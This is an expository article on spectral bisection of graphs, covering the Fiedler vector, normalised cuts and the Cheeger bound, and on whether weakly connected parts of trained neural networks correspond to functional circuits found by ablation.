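# Spectral bisection of trained neural networks: do weakly connected parts match functional circuits?

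## What does it mean for a trained network to contain modules?

Spectral bisection divides a graph (a set of points with links between them) into two parts with little linkage between them. It is named after the spectrum, or set of eigenvalues, of a matrix that describes the graph. Computer scientists worked on dividing graphs well before anyone tried it on neural networks. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) describes one motive, which was to share tasks among parallel processors, where every link across the divide requires communication. A trained neural network is also a graph, with neurons as points and weights as links. Spectral bisection chooses where to divide it using the Fiedler vector, which gives each neuron a number computed from the weights. Researchers hope that the two parts will be modules, but people use that word for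 two different claims, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary.

### Neurons, weights and layers

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a guess at what the image shows. It is made of neurons, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias outputs 5 for the inputs 3 and 1, and 0 for the inputs 1 and 3. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, treats the network as a function approximator. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the loss, a measure of the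 network's error on a set of examples.

A multilayer perceptron arranges its neurons in layers, and those between the input and output are called hidden layers. Every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example with four inputs, five hidden neurons and three outputs, which has 35 weights. This pattern of connections doesn't favour any particular grouping of the hidden neurons, so if the trained network has modules, they come from the weight values it learned in training.

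Convolutional networks, which are used mostly for images, slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. The map of responses from one filter is a channel. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) counts each channel as one neuron when representing these networks as graphs. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, handle text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's, small multilayer perceptrons process each list separately, and both add their results to the lists.

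Pruning means setting some of a network's weights to zero, usually the smallest, and often training further to recover accuracy. Filan and colleagues pruned their multilayer perceptrons until 90% of the weights were zero. Most pairs of neurons in adjacent layers then have no connection, so the network can be described more literally as a set of points with links between some of them.

### Two senses of "module"

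In his dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), Filan splits modularity into structural separation and functional specialisation. A structural module is a set of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. A functional module is a set of neurons that carries out an identifiable part of the network's task.

One task that Filan and colleagues built illustrates the difference. They squeezed two handwritten digits side by side into one image and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, so the correct answer for a 7 next to an 8 is 5. A sensible way to do this would be for some neurons to process the left digit, others to process the right digit, and a few more to combine the results. Suppose somebody examines a trained network and claims to have found the neurons that process the left digit.

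A structural claim can be checked from the weights alone, by comparing the total size of the weights among the neurons that supposedly read the left digit with the total size of the weights between those neurons and the rest of the network. Testing a functional claim requires running the network on pairs of digits. The test is whether these neurons' activations follow the left digit and ignore the right one, and whether the network misreads only the left digit when the neurons are disabled. The results depend on the images and on what counts as the task.

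In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) similarly distinguish research on structural modules, which starts from weights, from research on functional modules, which starts from activations, and say the relationship between the two is unclear. Béna and Goodman (2021) note in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that functional modularity is also harder to measure. One difficulty is that two neurons can be functionally similar because they respond similarly to changes in the input or because they have similar effects on the output. Lange and colleagues call these "upstream" and "downstream" similarity.

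They also consider a test of function from the engineer Hod Lipson, which measures how much the dependence of a system's performance on one element changes when another element changes. In a network this is a second derivative, ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, where L is the loss and hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of two neurons. If it is zero for every pair of neurons drawn from two different groups, then, at least for small changes, what happens in one group doesn't affect how much the other group matters. This standard is demanding, and functional separation is a matter of degree. Even perfect left-hand and right-hand digit readers would fail the test, because reading the left digit as one too high does no harm to the sum if the network also reads the right digit as one too low.

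### Circuits and ablation

Activations show what a group of neurons responds to, but not necessarily what the network uses it for. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, therefore prefer to intervene on the network. They usually study circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, whose nodes are components (neurons, attention heads, whole layers) and whose edges are the flows of information between them. Filan's dissertation mentions an early example from an image classifier, in which a car detector combines the outputs of a window detector, a car-body detector and a wheel detector. Calling such a subnetwork a circuit should mean that interventions show it carries out a particular behaviour.

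The standard intervention is ablation, which switches off part of a network to see what it contributed. "Off" needs a definition. Experimenters may replace the activations of the ablated part with zeros, with their average values, or with values recorded while the network was processing a different input. Two tests then follow. A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if keeping it alone, with everything else ablated, preserves the behaviour. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores:

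necessity = 1 − (performance with the part ablated) / (performance of the intact network)

sufficiency = (performance with everything but the part ablated) / (performance of the intact network)

If a network scores 0.90 on a task, 0.18 without a given part and 0.81 with only that part, the part has a necessity of 0.8 (the share of the score lost without it) and a sufficiency of 0.9 (the share kept with it alone). Versions of these measures differ in what is switched off. For sufficiency, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) requires the behaviour to survive when every connection outside the circuit is cut.

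Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give an example small enough to describe in full. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, and searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Early in the network, a detector neuron responds to opening quotation marks of either kind, while a classifier neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the classifier's output to where the string must end. This circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Across the tasks, the model still performed well when the researchers froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation,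 but performance dropped sharply when they froze the few nodes inside it instead.

A circuit should be small as well as necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Otherwise the whole network would qualify, since it is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task. If a network has a backup for some computation, ablating the main circuit may change very little, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the circuit did nothing. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that they typically account for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

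A single ablation can't show that two parts of a network do different things, because removing almost any large piece hurts almost everything. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, apply this standard to artificial networks, and it is a good working definition of "separate functions". In the two-digit task, a double dissociation would mean that ablating one group impairs reading of only the left digit, and ablating another impairs reading of only the right.

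None of these definitions refers to weak connections. The two neurons and two attention channels central to the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of their network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A circuit can be small, necessary and sufficient even when its components have many connections it doesn't use.

### Why the two senses might coincide

Structural modules are attractive because they would take little work to find. Modern networks have up to trillions of weights, and a single neuron may have links to more than 10,000 others, so reading the weights one at a time is impractical. Filan draws a comparison with computer programs, where a programmer can understand one routine without holding the rest of the code in mind. In a system without modules, each component can be understood only together with a large fraction of the others. If a trained network divided into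 weakly linked parts, each with its own job, a researcher could study the parts separately and then work out how they fit together.

The researcher could also find the parts from the weights alone, without running the network. Ablation experiments need a behaviour to test and inputs that produce it, so somebody must already suspect what the network is doing. Filan worries that two networks can act identically on every training example and then pursue different goals in new surroundings. Tests on familiar inputs would not distinguish them, but their weights differ, and a method that read structure directly from the weights would not depend on anyone thinking of the right input.

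It is reasonable to expect a network's structure to match its function. Neurons that work on the same sub-problem should have strong links because they use each other's results. Neurons that work on unrelated sub-problems, such as reading the left-hand and right-hand digits, have nothing to exchange until the final sum.

### Why they might come apart

The argument has gaps in both directions. One gap is that weak connections limit how much two parts exchange but don't make their functions different. For example, a network could contain two identical copies of a digit classifier and average their outputs. Hardly any connection weight would run between the copies, so a cut between them would look excellent, even though they do exactly the same job.

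Having few connections between two parts may not limit what they exchange very much, either. One connection can carry a number, which is enough to convey the identity of the left digit. In networks that feed their own activations back in over many steps, signals can also cross a boundary by long indirect routes. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) argues that structural modules become functional ones only if these multi-step paths respect the boundary too. The same paper says that work on biological networks has implicitly assumed that structure is sufficient for function, and that this assumption has been challenged. Neuroscientists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) cite it as a case where the complete map was not enough to explain how the nervous system produces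 the animal's behaviour.

Conversely, a network may compute separate functions without splitting into weakly connected parts. Consider a network that copies input *a* to its first output and input *b* to its second, using two hidden neurons and, for simplicity, no ReLU. One solution sets h₁ = a and h₂ = b, so its graph has two disconnected pieces. Another sets h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, and recovers the outputs as (h₁ + h₂)/2 = a and (h₁ − h₂)/2 = b. Both networks produce the same outputs for every input. But in the second, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and a cut that puts *a*'s input, one hidden neuron and *a*'s output on the same side severs half of the total connection weight.

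Ablating either hidden neuron of the mixed network spoils both outputs. Ablating the combination h₁ + h₂, while leaving h₁ − h₂ intact, spoils only the first output, and ablating h₁ − h₂ spoils only the second. This is a double dissociation, even though neither neuron is dedicated to one function. Saha and colleagues describe such modules as "rotated off the coordinate axes". The mixed network has no modules if a module must be a set of neurons, but it has two if a module only needs a separate function, and the weight graph does not show them.

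The mixing in this example differs from superposition, in which a network uses the same neurons to represent or compute more features than it has neurons. The example has two quantities and two neurons, and mixing alone hides the division. A more ordinary obstacle is that separate jobs often benefit from shared information. As Lange and colleagues point out, knowing what an object is helps locate it in a cluttered scene, and vice versa, so a network that does both well may link the two heavily.

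### Two implications

The question about modules is therefore really two questions, each an implication that could hold without the other.

- From cut to function: if little of a network's connection weight crosses some division of its neurons, then the two sides do separate jobs.
- From function to cut: if a network does two jobs separably, then some division of its neurons puts one job on each side with little connection weight crossing between them.

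Neither implication holds for every possible network. The twin classifiers are a counterexample to inferring function from a cut, and the mixed network is a counterexample to inferring a cut from function. But these networks were constructed rather than trained. Only experiments can settle how often each implication holds in trained networks, which is what matters in practice.

If the inference from cut to function were reliable, researchers could use a sparse cut to locate where one function ends and another begins. Showing that it is reliable would take evidence about function, because bisection algorithms return two groups for any graph, and Amer and Maul warn that the groups need not reflect real structure. If the inference from function to cut were reliable, failing to find a sparse cut would mean that the network had no separate functions to find. Researchers test the first inference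 by ablating each side of a cut to see what breaks, and the second by starting with two known functions and measuring the connections between them.

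## How does the Fiedler vector divide a graph in two?

A large graph can be cut in two in an enormous number of ways, and spectral bisection chooses one by computing an eigenvector. The method works on any undirected graph whose edge weights are zero or positive. Turning a trained network into such a graph involves further choices, but a graph with six nodes is enough to show how the method works. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and each edge of the triangles has weight 1. An edge of weight 0.1 joins node 3 to node 4. The obvious cut is through this weak edge, so the method's result is easy to check.

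### What makes a cut good

The degree of a node is the total weight of its edges, and the volume of a set of nodes is the sum of their degrees. Nodes 3 and 4 have degree 2.1 and the other four have degree 2, so each triangle has volume 6.1.

The simplest criterion is to cut as little weight as possible. Fast exact algorithms exist for this, but the lightest cut often separates one node from everything else (von Luxburg, 2007, *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*). If a seventh node were attached to node 1 by an edge of weight 0.02, the lightest cut would remove that node and leave the triangles joined. A useful criterion must therefore also account for the size of each side.

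Conductance (φ) does this by dividing the weight that crosses the cut by the volume of the side with less volume. The normalised cut, or n-cut, uses both sides. If S and T are the two sides, and cut(S, T) is the weight crossing between them, then

n-cut(S, T) = cut(S, T)/vol(S) + cut(S, T)/vol(T)

Separating the two triangles gives a conductance of 0.1/6.1, or about 0.016, and an n-cut of twice that, about 0.033. Detaching the seventh node gives an n-cut just above 1, because the weight of the cut edge equals the node's entire volume.

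Shi and Malik (2000) introduced the n-cut in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation* to divide images into regions. They showed that it equals 2 minus the sum of two fractions, where each fraction is the share of one side's volume that stays inside that side. Minimising the links between the two sides, relative to volume, is therefore the same as maximising the links within them, relative to volume.

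The n-cut can also be interpreted through a random walk, in which a walker moves along the edges and chooses each one with probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, cut(S, T)/vol(S) is the probability that a walker in S moves to T on the next step. In the six-node graph that probability is 1.6%, so the walker changes triangles about once every 61 steps.

### The Laplacian

Spectral methods replace the two sides of a cut with one number for each node. The edge weights form a symmetric matrix A, whose entry in row i and column j is the weight wᵢⱼ between nodes i and j. The matrix D has the nodes' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The unnormalised Laplacian is L = D − A. In the example, the row of L for node 3 is (−1, −1, 2.1, −0.1, 0, 0).

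If x is a vector that gives node i the number xᵢ, then

xᵀLx = Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

where the sum takes each edge once. To see why, follow a single edge. Its weight is part of the degree of both of its ends, so D contributes wᵢⱼxᵢ² + wᵢⱼxⱼ². The weight also appears twice in A, once in each direction, which contributes −2wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ. Together these make wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)².

So xᵀLx is a penalty for giving different numbers to nodes that share an edge, with larger penalties for heavier edges. The vector (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) changes only across the weak edge, so its penalty is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. The vector (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) also changes across four of the triangle edges, which raises its penalty to 16.4. A vector with a low penalty changes mainly where the edges are weak, which is where a good cut should go.

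### From the best cut to an eigenvector

The connection to the n-cut is exact for the right choice of numbers. Give every node in S the value 1/vol(S) and every node in T the value −1/vol(T). Only edges that cross the cut contribute to the penalty, and the difference across each of them is 1/vol(S) + 1/vol(T), so

xᵀLx = cut(S, T) × (1/vol(S) + 1/vol(T))²

The size of the vector, with each node counted in proportion to its degree, is

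xᵀDx = Σ dᵢxᵢ² = 1/vol(S) + 1/vol(T)

Dividing the first by the second gives cut(S, T) × (1/vol(S) + 1/vol(T)), which is the n-cut. These vectors also satisfy Σ dᵢxᵢ = 0, because the terms for S add up to 1 and the terms for T add up to −1.

Finding the best cut therefore means minimising xᵀLx / xᵀDx over vectors that satisfy this balance condition and take only two values. The restriction to two values makes the problem hard. Six nodes allow 31 divisions, which a computer can check one by one, but 100 nodes allow more than 10²⁹. Shi and Malik include a proof by Papadimitriou that minimising the n-cut exactly is NP-complete, even for graphs laid out as grids, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

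The way round the difficulty is to relax the problem, which means dropping the restriction and letting every node have any real number. The balance condition has to stay, because otherwise the best vector would give all nodes the same number and score zero without dividing anything. The relaxed problem has a standard solution in linear algebra. Its minimum lies at a vector that satisfies

Lx = λDx, or equivalently D⁻¹Lx = λx

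for some number λ. In other words x is an eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian D⁻¹L, a vector that the matrix only rescales, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying Lx = λDx by xᵀ on the left gives xᵀLx = λxᵀDx, so each eigenvector's score is its own eigenvalue. The lowest eigenvalue is 0 and belongs to the constant vector, which the balance condition excludes. The best remaining score is the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ2, the algebraic connectivity. Its eigenvector is the Fiedler vector.

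The relaxed problem allows every vector that the original problem allows, so λ2 can't be larger than the smallest n-cut. In the example, λ2 is about 0.0314 and the smallest n-cut is about 0.0328.

The same argument works if we measure each side by its number of nodes instead of its volume. The criterion is then called the "ratio cut", and the relaxed solution is the second eigenvector of L itself. This makes little difference for the two triangles, where the unnormalised λ2 is about 0.064 and its eigenvector has the same signs. But once the seventh node is attached, it has the opposite sign from the other six in the unnormalised eigenvector, so the method cuts off that single node, while the normalised version keeps it with its triangle. von Luxburg warns of this behaviour when the unnormalised eigenvalue isn't well below the smallest degree in the graph. Here the eigenvalue is about 0.0215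 and the smallest degree is 0.02. She recommends D⁻¹L, partly for this reason.

### The algorithm on two triangles

Spectral bisection takes four steps:

1. Build A from the edge weights.
2. Add up each row to get the degrees, and form L = D − A.
3. Solve Lx = λDx for the second-smallest eigenvalue and its eigenvector.
4. Put nodes with positive entries on one side and nodes with negative entries on the other, or try several thresholds and keep the one with the lowest n-cut.

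Only the relative sizes of an eigenvector's entries matter, so the table scales the vector to make its largest entries 1. Multiplying every entry by −1 would give an equally valid Fiedler vector, so which side is positive is arbitrary.

| Node | Degree | Entry in the Fiedler vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.937 |
| 4 | 2.1 | −0.937 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 |
| 6 | 2 | −1 |

The signs of the entries separate the two triangles. The two joining nodes have entries about 6% smaller in magnitude than the others. This follows from the eigenvector equation, D⁻¹Lx = λx, which means that the weighted average of the entries of a node's neighbours equals (1 − λ) times the node's own entry. Node 1's neighbours have entries 1 and 0.937, which average 0.969, or 1 − 0.031. Node 3 has a weak edge to a node of the opposite sign, which lowers its neighbours' average further, so its own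 entry must be smaller.

Because of the ties, only three thresholds give different divisions. The threshold at zero has an n-cut of 0.033. Each of the other two separates a pair of nodes from the third node in their triangle and has an n-cut of 0.74. This search takes little computation even in a large graph, since n nodes sorted by their entries can be divided in at most n − 1 places. Shi and Malik tried evenly spaced thresholds and found that a small number was enough for their images, where the entries usually fell into well-separated groups.

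Another option is to split at the median entry, which gives two sides of equal size. Pothen, Simon and Liou (1990) did this in *Partitioning Sparse Matrices with Eigenvectors of Graphs* to share the work of a large calculation evenly between processors. Splitting at the median is a poor choice for finding groups of unknown size. Suppose four nodes are all connected to each other, two more are connected to each other, and a single edge joins the four to the two, all with weight 1. Splitting by sign gives the groups of four and two, with an n-cut of 0.41. Splitting at the median moves one node out of the group of four, cuts three edges instead of one, and raises the n-cut to 0.76.

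Finding the eigenvector takes most of the computation. Computing all the eigenvectors of a graph with n nodes takes a number of operations proportional to n³, but bisection needs only one eigenvector, and often only the signs of its entries. The Lanczos method finds it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix, which is fast when most of the matrix's entries are zero. Shi and Malik found that when each pixel was linked to a large neighbourhood, they could delete up to 90% of the links at random without affecting the eigenvector solution.

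### Why separate parts give zeros

Suppose the weak edge is missing, so that the triangles are disconnected. A vector with eigenvalue 0 must have xᵀLx = 0. Since xᵀLx is a sum of terms that can't be negative, every term must be zero, so any two nodes joined by an edge must have the same entry. The entries are therefore constant within each triangle, but the constants can differ between the two triangles. One such vector is 1 on the first triangle and 0 on the second, and another is the reverse. There are only two independent vectors of this kind, so the eigenvalue 0 occurs twice.

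By the same reasoning, a graph in k disconnected parts has exactly k zero eigenvalues, with one eigenvector marking each part, so λ2 is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. A node with no edges counts as its own part, but its degree is zero and has no inverse, so such nodes have to be removed before using D⁻¹L.

Adding a weak edge between the triangles changes the matrix and its eigenvalues slightly. Without the edge, the normalised eigenvalues of the two triangles are 0 twice and 1.5 four times. With it, they are 0, 0.031, 1.45, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.52. One eigenvalue stays at zero because the constant vector always has a penalty of zero. The other zero, λ2, becomes a small positive number because a vector that is constant on each triangle but differs between them now has a positive penalty at the joining edge. When that edge's weight is small, λ2 is about a third of the weight, for example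 0.0033 for a weight of 0.01. If the joining edge is as strong as the others, λ2 rises to 0.20. The signs still separate the triangles, but the joining nodes' entries are 41% smaller than the rest.

The eigenvector is also stable under small changes in the weights, provided there is a large gap between the near-zero eigenvalues and the next one. Von Luxburg bases this argument on the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits the eigenvectors' rotation to at most the size of the change in the matrix divided by that gap. For the unnormalised Laplacian of the triangles, the change has size 0.2 and the gap is about 2.94, so the sine of the angle between the spaces spanned by the old and new eigenvectors is at most 0.068, and its actual value is 0.031. When the gap is narrow, the bound guarantees little, and a small change in the weights may produce a quite different division.

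### Where the method came from

In 1973, Donath and Hoffman proposed dividing graphs with eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix A, which lacks the Laplacian's degree terms. Both Pothen and colleagues and von Luxburg credit them with the first spectral partitions. If a graph has two disconnected parts and one has much heavier edges, the two leading eigenvectors of A may both describe the heavy part and miss the other entirely. The Laplacian avoids this problem because it always has exactly one zero eigenvalue for each part.

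In the same year, *Algebraic connectivity of graphs* (Fiedler, 1973) gave λ2 its name. Working with the unnormalised Laplacian of unweighted graphs, Fiedler proved that λ2 is zero only for disconnected graphs, that adding edges never lowers it, and that, except in complete graphs, it never exceeds the number of nodes that must be removed to disconnect the graph. His examples show that λ2 depends on more than the number of edges that must be removed to do so. Removing one edge is enough to disconnect either a chain of nodes or a star, in which every outer node connects only to a centre. But a star has an algebraic connectivity of 1 however large it is, while a chain of 100 nodes has one of about 0.001. Removing an edge from the star detaches only a single node, whereas removing the middle edge of the chain cuts it in half.

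von Luxburg also traces the idea of dividing a graph by the eigenvector to this paper, but it deals only with the eigenvalue. The eigenvector came two years later, in Fiedler (1975), in *A property of eigenvectors of nonnegative symmetric matrices*. Kirkland, Rocha and Trevisan (2015), in *Algebraic connectivity of k-connected graphs*, restate the main result. In a connected graph, the nodes with entries of at least −r form a connected set for any r ≥ 0, and so do the nodes with entries of at most r. If no entry is exactly zero, setting r to zero shows that both sides of the sign split are connected. A threshold other than zero guarantees this only for the side that contains zero.

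Pothen and colleagues turned these results into a practical algorithm in 1990. They needed to reorder the rows of large matrices with mostly zero entries so that several processors could work at once, which required finding a small set of nodes whose removal would split the matrix's graph in half. On average, their spectral method found sets about half the size of those from a method in Sparspak, a software package for such problems. They attributed the difference to their method's use of the whole graph, where earlier algorithms used local information about each node's neighbours. The eigenvalue λ2 also indicated how hard a graph was to split. One of their test graphs had an unnormalised λ2 of 0.65, and splitting it required removing 12% of its nodes. A grid of 80 by 80 nodes with links to diagonal neighbours had a λ2 of 0.0046 and required removing just over 1%.

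Shi and Malik then brought the method to computer vision. Their nodes were pixels, with heavy edges between pixels that were close together and similar in brightness. Instead of requiring the two parts to have equal numbers of nodes, they minimized the normalized cut. Von Luxburg lists their paper among those that made spectral clustering popular in machine learning.

### What the relaxation can miss

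The Fiedler vector solves the relaxed problem exactly, but rounding it to two sides can give a much worse cut than the best one. Von Luxburg describes an example constructed by Guattery and Miller, a ladder with the rungs missing from one half. It is called the "cockroach graph" because of its two loose rails. If each half of each rail has k nodes, the best balanced cut separates the half with rungs from the half without and severs two edges. Unnormalised spectral bisection instead cuts lengthwise between the rails and severs all k rungs, so with k = 10 it cuts ten edges instead of two. Fiedler's theorem suggests why. Splitting a vector without zeros by sign always gives two connected sides, but the best cut puts the two loose rails on the same side with no link between them.

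In this family of graphs, the spectral cut is k/2 times worse than the best cut, so no constant bounds how much worse a spectral cut can be. The Cheeger bound gives a weaker guarantee by relating λ2 to the conductance. Von Luxburg says that the spectral relaxation is popular because it is a standard problem that is easy to solve, not because its solutions are particularly good.

A second difficulty arises when two cuts are equally good. A square grid divides just as well down the middle as across it, so the second and third eigenvalues are equal. Any mixture of the two eigenvectors is then a Fiedler vector, and the software may return one that follows neither natural cut. Pothen and colleagues note that such a mixture generally gives a larger separator, although their calculation by chance produced a vector that gives one of the good cuts.

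Some graphs have no distinct boundary. In a chain of 100 nodes with equal weights, the entries of the Fiedler vector change gradually from one end to the other. Cutting in the middle gives an n-cut of 0.0202, and cutting after the 40th node gives 0.0211. Both numbers are small, but nothing about the chain makes the middle edge a boundary. Shi and Malik regarded such divisions as unstable and rejected them. To detect them, they sorted the entries into a histogram and compared its emptiest bin with its fullest, because entries that fall into two groups leave some bins nearly empty and gradually changing entries do not.

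### More than two parts

Bisecting a graph and then bisecting each side gives more than two parts. Shi and Malik repeated this until the n-cut exceeded a set limit. K-way spectral clustering instead uses several eigenvectors at once.

For k parts, the n-cut is the sum of each part's outgoing weight divided by its volume. The same derivation works if each part S has its own vector, with entries 1/√vol(S) for nodes in S and 0 elsewhere. The penalty xᵀLx for this vector is the weight leaving S divided by vol(S), so the n-cut is the sum of the k penalties. If the entries can again be any real numbers, but the vectors must remain suitably independent, the eigenvectors of the k smallest eigenvalues minimize this sum. The sum of those eigenvalues can't exceed the smallest n-cut for k parts.

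These eigenvectors give each node k numbers, its coordinates in a k-dimensional space. Nodes in the same strongly connected group are close together in this space. In one of von Luxburg's examples, 200 data points fall into four clusters. Every pair of points is joined by an edge, and closer pairs have heavier edges. The sign of the second eigenvector separates clusters 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, the third separates 1 and 4 from 2 and 3, and the fourth separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. Each cluster therefore has its own combination of signs, although no single eigenvector identifies all four clusters.

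The last step is usually k-means. This algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. For the two triangles, the first coordinate is the same for every node and the second is the entry in the table above, so k-means with k = 2 returns the triangles. Von Luxburg stresses that almost any clustering algorithm will work in place of k-means if the groups are distinct, because the eigenvectors have already separated them.

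k still has to be chosen, and a common rule is to set it to the number of eigenvalues below a large gap. In the six-node graph, the second eigenvalue is 0.031 and the third is 1.45, which suggests two groups. The rule works well for distinct clusters, but in von Luxburg's examples the gap shrinks as the clusters begin to overlap and then disappears. k-means returns k groups even when there is no gap.

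## What does the Cheeger bound guarantee about a cut?

The algebraic connectivity λ2 is zero exactly when a graph is disconnected. The Cheeger bound extends this to graphs that are nearly disconnected. For the normalised Laplacian of any graph with positive edge weights,

λ2/2 ≤ φ ≤ √(2λ2)

where φ is the lowest conductance of any cut. Like the smallest n-cut, φ is too hard to compute exactly in a large graph, but the bound gives a range for it from a single eigenvalue. For the two triangles joined by a weak edge, λ2 is 0.0314, which puts φ between 0.0157 and 0.25. Its actual value is 0.0164.

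Jeff Cheeger proved the original inequality in 1970 for manifolds, which are curved spaces such as the surface of a sphere. A narrow neck in a manifold is the counterpart of a sparse cut in a graph. Dodziuk (1984) extended Cheeger's lower bound on the eigenvalue to graphs in *Difference equations, isoperimetric inequality and transience of certain random walks*, and Alon and Milman published a graph version in 1985.

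### Why a sparse cut makes λ2 small

The left side of the bound takes one more step from the derivation of the Fiedler vector. The two-valued vector for any cut has a score equal to the n-cut, so λ2 can't exceed the n-cut. Take the cut with the lowest conductance, and let S be the side with less volume and T the other side. Then

λ2 ≤ cut(S, T)/vol(S) + cut(S, T)/vol(T) ≤ 2 × cut(S, T)/vol(S) = 2φ

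The second step holds because T has at least as much volume as S.

The lower bound makes it possible to prove that a graph has no sparse cut without checking every division. If λ2 is 0.5, every division severs at least a quarter of the smaller side's volume.

### Why a small λ2 guarantees a sparse cut

The right side of the inequality is harder to prove because the Fiedler vector can take many values, while a cut must assign each node to one of two sides. The lecture notes *Cheeger's Inequality* give a proof that chooses a threshold at random, using an idea from the computer scientist Luca Trevisan.

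The first step keeps only one side of the Fiedler vector x. Either the nodes with positive entries or those with negative entries have at most half the total volume. Suppose it is the positive ones, and let y equal x on those nodes and zero elsewhere. Setting the other entries to zero doesn't raise the score. In the eigenvector equation, λ2 times a node's entry equals the entry minus the weighted average of its neighbours' entries. For a positive node, replacing negative neighbours with zeros can't lower that average, so the difference can't grow, and yᵀLy ≤ λ2 yᵀDy.

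Next, scale y so that its largest entry is 1, pick a number t at random between 0 and 1, and let S contain the nodes with yᵢ² ≥ t. Node i belongs to S with probability yᵢ², so the expected volume of S is Σ dᵢyᵢ² = yᵀDy. The cut severs the edge between i and j when t falls between yᵢ² and yⱼ², which has probability |yᵢ² − yⱼ²|. The expected weight of the cut is therefore

Σ wᵢⱼ|yᵢ² − yⱼ²| = Σ wᵢⱼ|yᵢ − yⱼ|(yᵢ + yⱼ) ≤ √(Σ wᵢⱼ(yᵢ − yⱼ)²) × √(Σ wᵢⱼ(yᵢ + yⱼ)²)

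by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The sum under the first root is yᵀLy, which is at most λ2 yᵀDy. The sum under the second is at most 2yᵀDy, because (a + b)² never exceeds 2a² + 2b². Multiplying the roots gives

expected cut weight ≤ √(2λ2) × expected volume

If every threshold gave a cut with conductance above √(2λ2), the expected cut weight would exceed its upper bound. So at least one threshold must give a cut with conductance at most √(2λ2).

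Every set S in the proof comes from a threshold on the Fiedler vector, so an algorithm that searches all thresholds will find a cut with conductance of at most √(2λ2). The left side of the bound gives λ2 ≤ 2φ, so this conductance is at most 2√φ. If the best cut has a conductance of 0.0001, the algorithm will find one with a conductance of at most 0.02, which could still be 200 times the minimum.

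### How tight the bound is

The square root arises because xᵀLx squares the differences in x across edges. If x falls from 1 to 0 across a single edge of weight 1, the penalty is 1. If it falls in ten equal steps along a chain of ten such edges, the penalty is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Either way, separating the two ends requires cutting only one edge of weight 1. A long chain therefore lowers λ2 much more than it lowers the weight of the best cut.

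Three graphs show the range of possibilities. The nodes of a ten-dimensional hypercube are the 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, and edges join strings that differ in one digit.

| Graph | λ2/2 | φ | √(2λ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two triangles | 0.0157 | 0.0164 | 0.251 |
| Ten-dimensional hypercube | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.632 |
| Chain of 100 nodes | 0.00025 | 0.0101 | 0.0317 |

The hypercube meets the lower bound exactly. Dividing its nodes by their first digit cuts one of each node's ten edges, which gives a conductance of 0.1. Chains are near the upper bound. *Bipartition of graphs based on the normalized cut and spectral methods* (Perera and Mizoguchi, 2012) gives λ2 = 1 − cos(π/(n − 1)) for a chain of n nodes, so √(2λ2) is about π/(n − 1). For even n, the best cut has conductance 1/(n − 1), so the upper bound is too high by a factor of about π, however long the chain is.

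The table also shows why λ2 is a poor measure for comparing graphs. The chain's λ2 is 62 times smaller than the triangles', but its φ is only 1.6 times smaller. A low λ2 can come from a weak link or from length, so a network with many layers can have a low λ2 simply because it is long.

By the Cheeger bound, a graph has no cut with conductance below 0.1 if λ2 is at least 0.2, and has at least one if λ2 is below 0.005. Between those values, λ2 alone isn't enough to tell. But the conductance of any cut the algorithm finds is also an upper limit on φ, and it is often much lower than √(2λ2). For the triangles, the conductance of the cut found narrows the range for φ from 0.0157–0.251 to 0.0157–0.0164.

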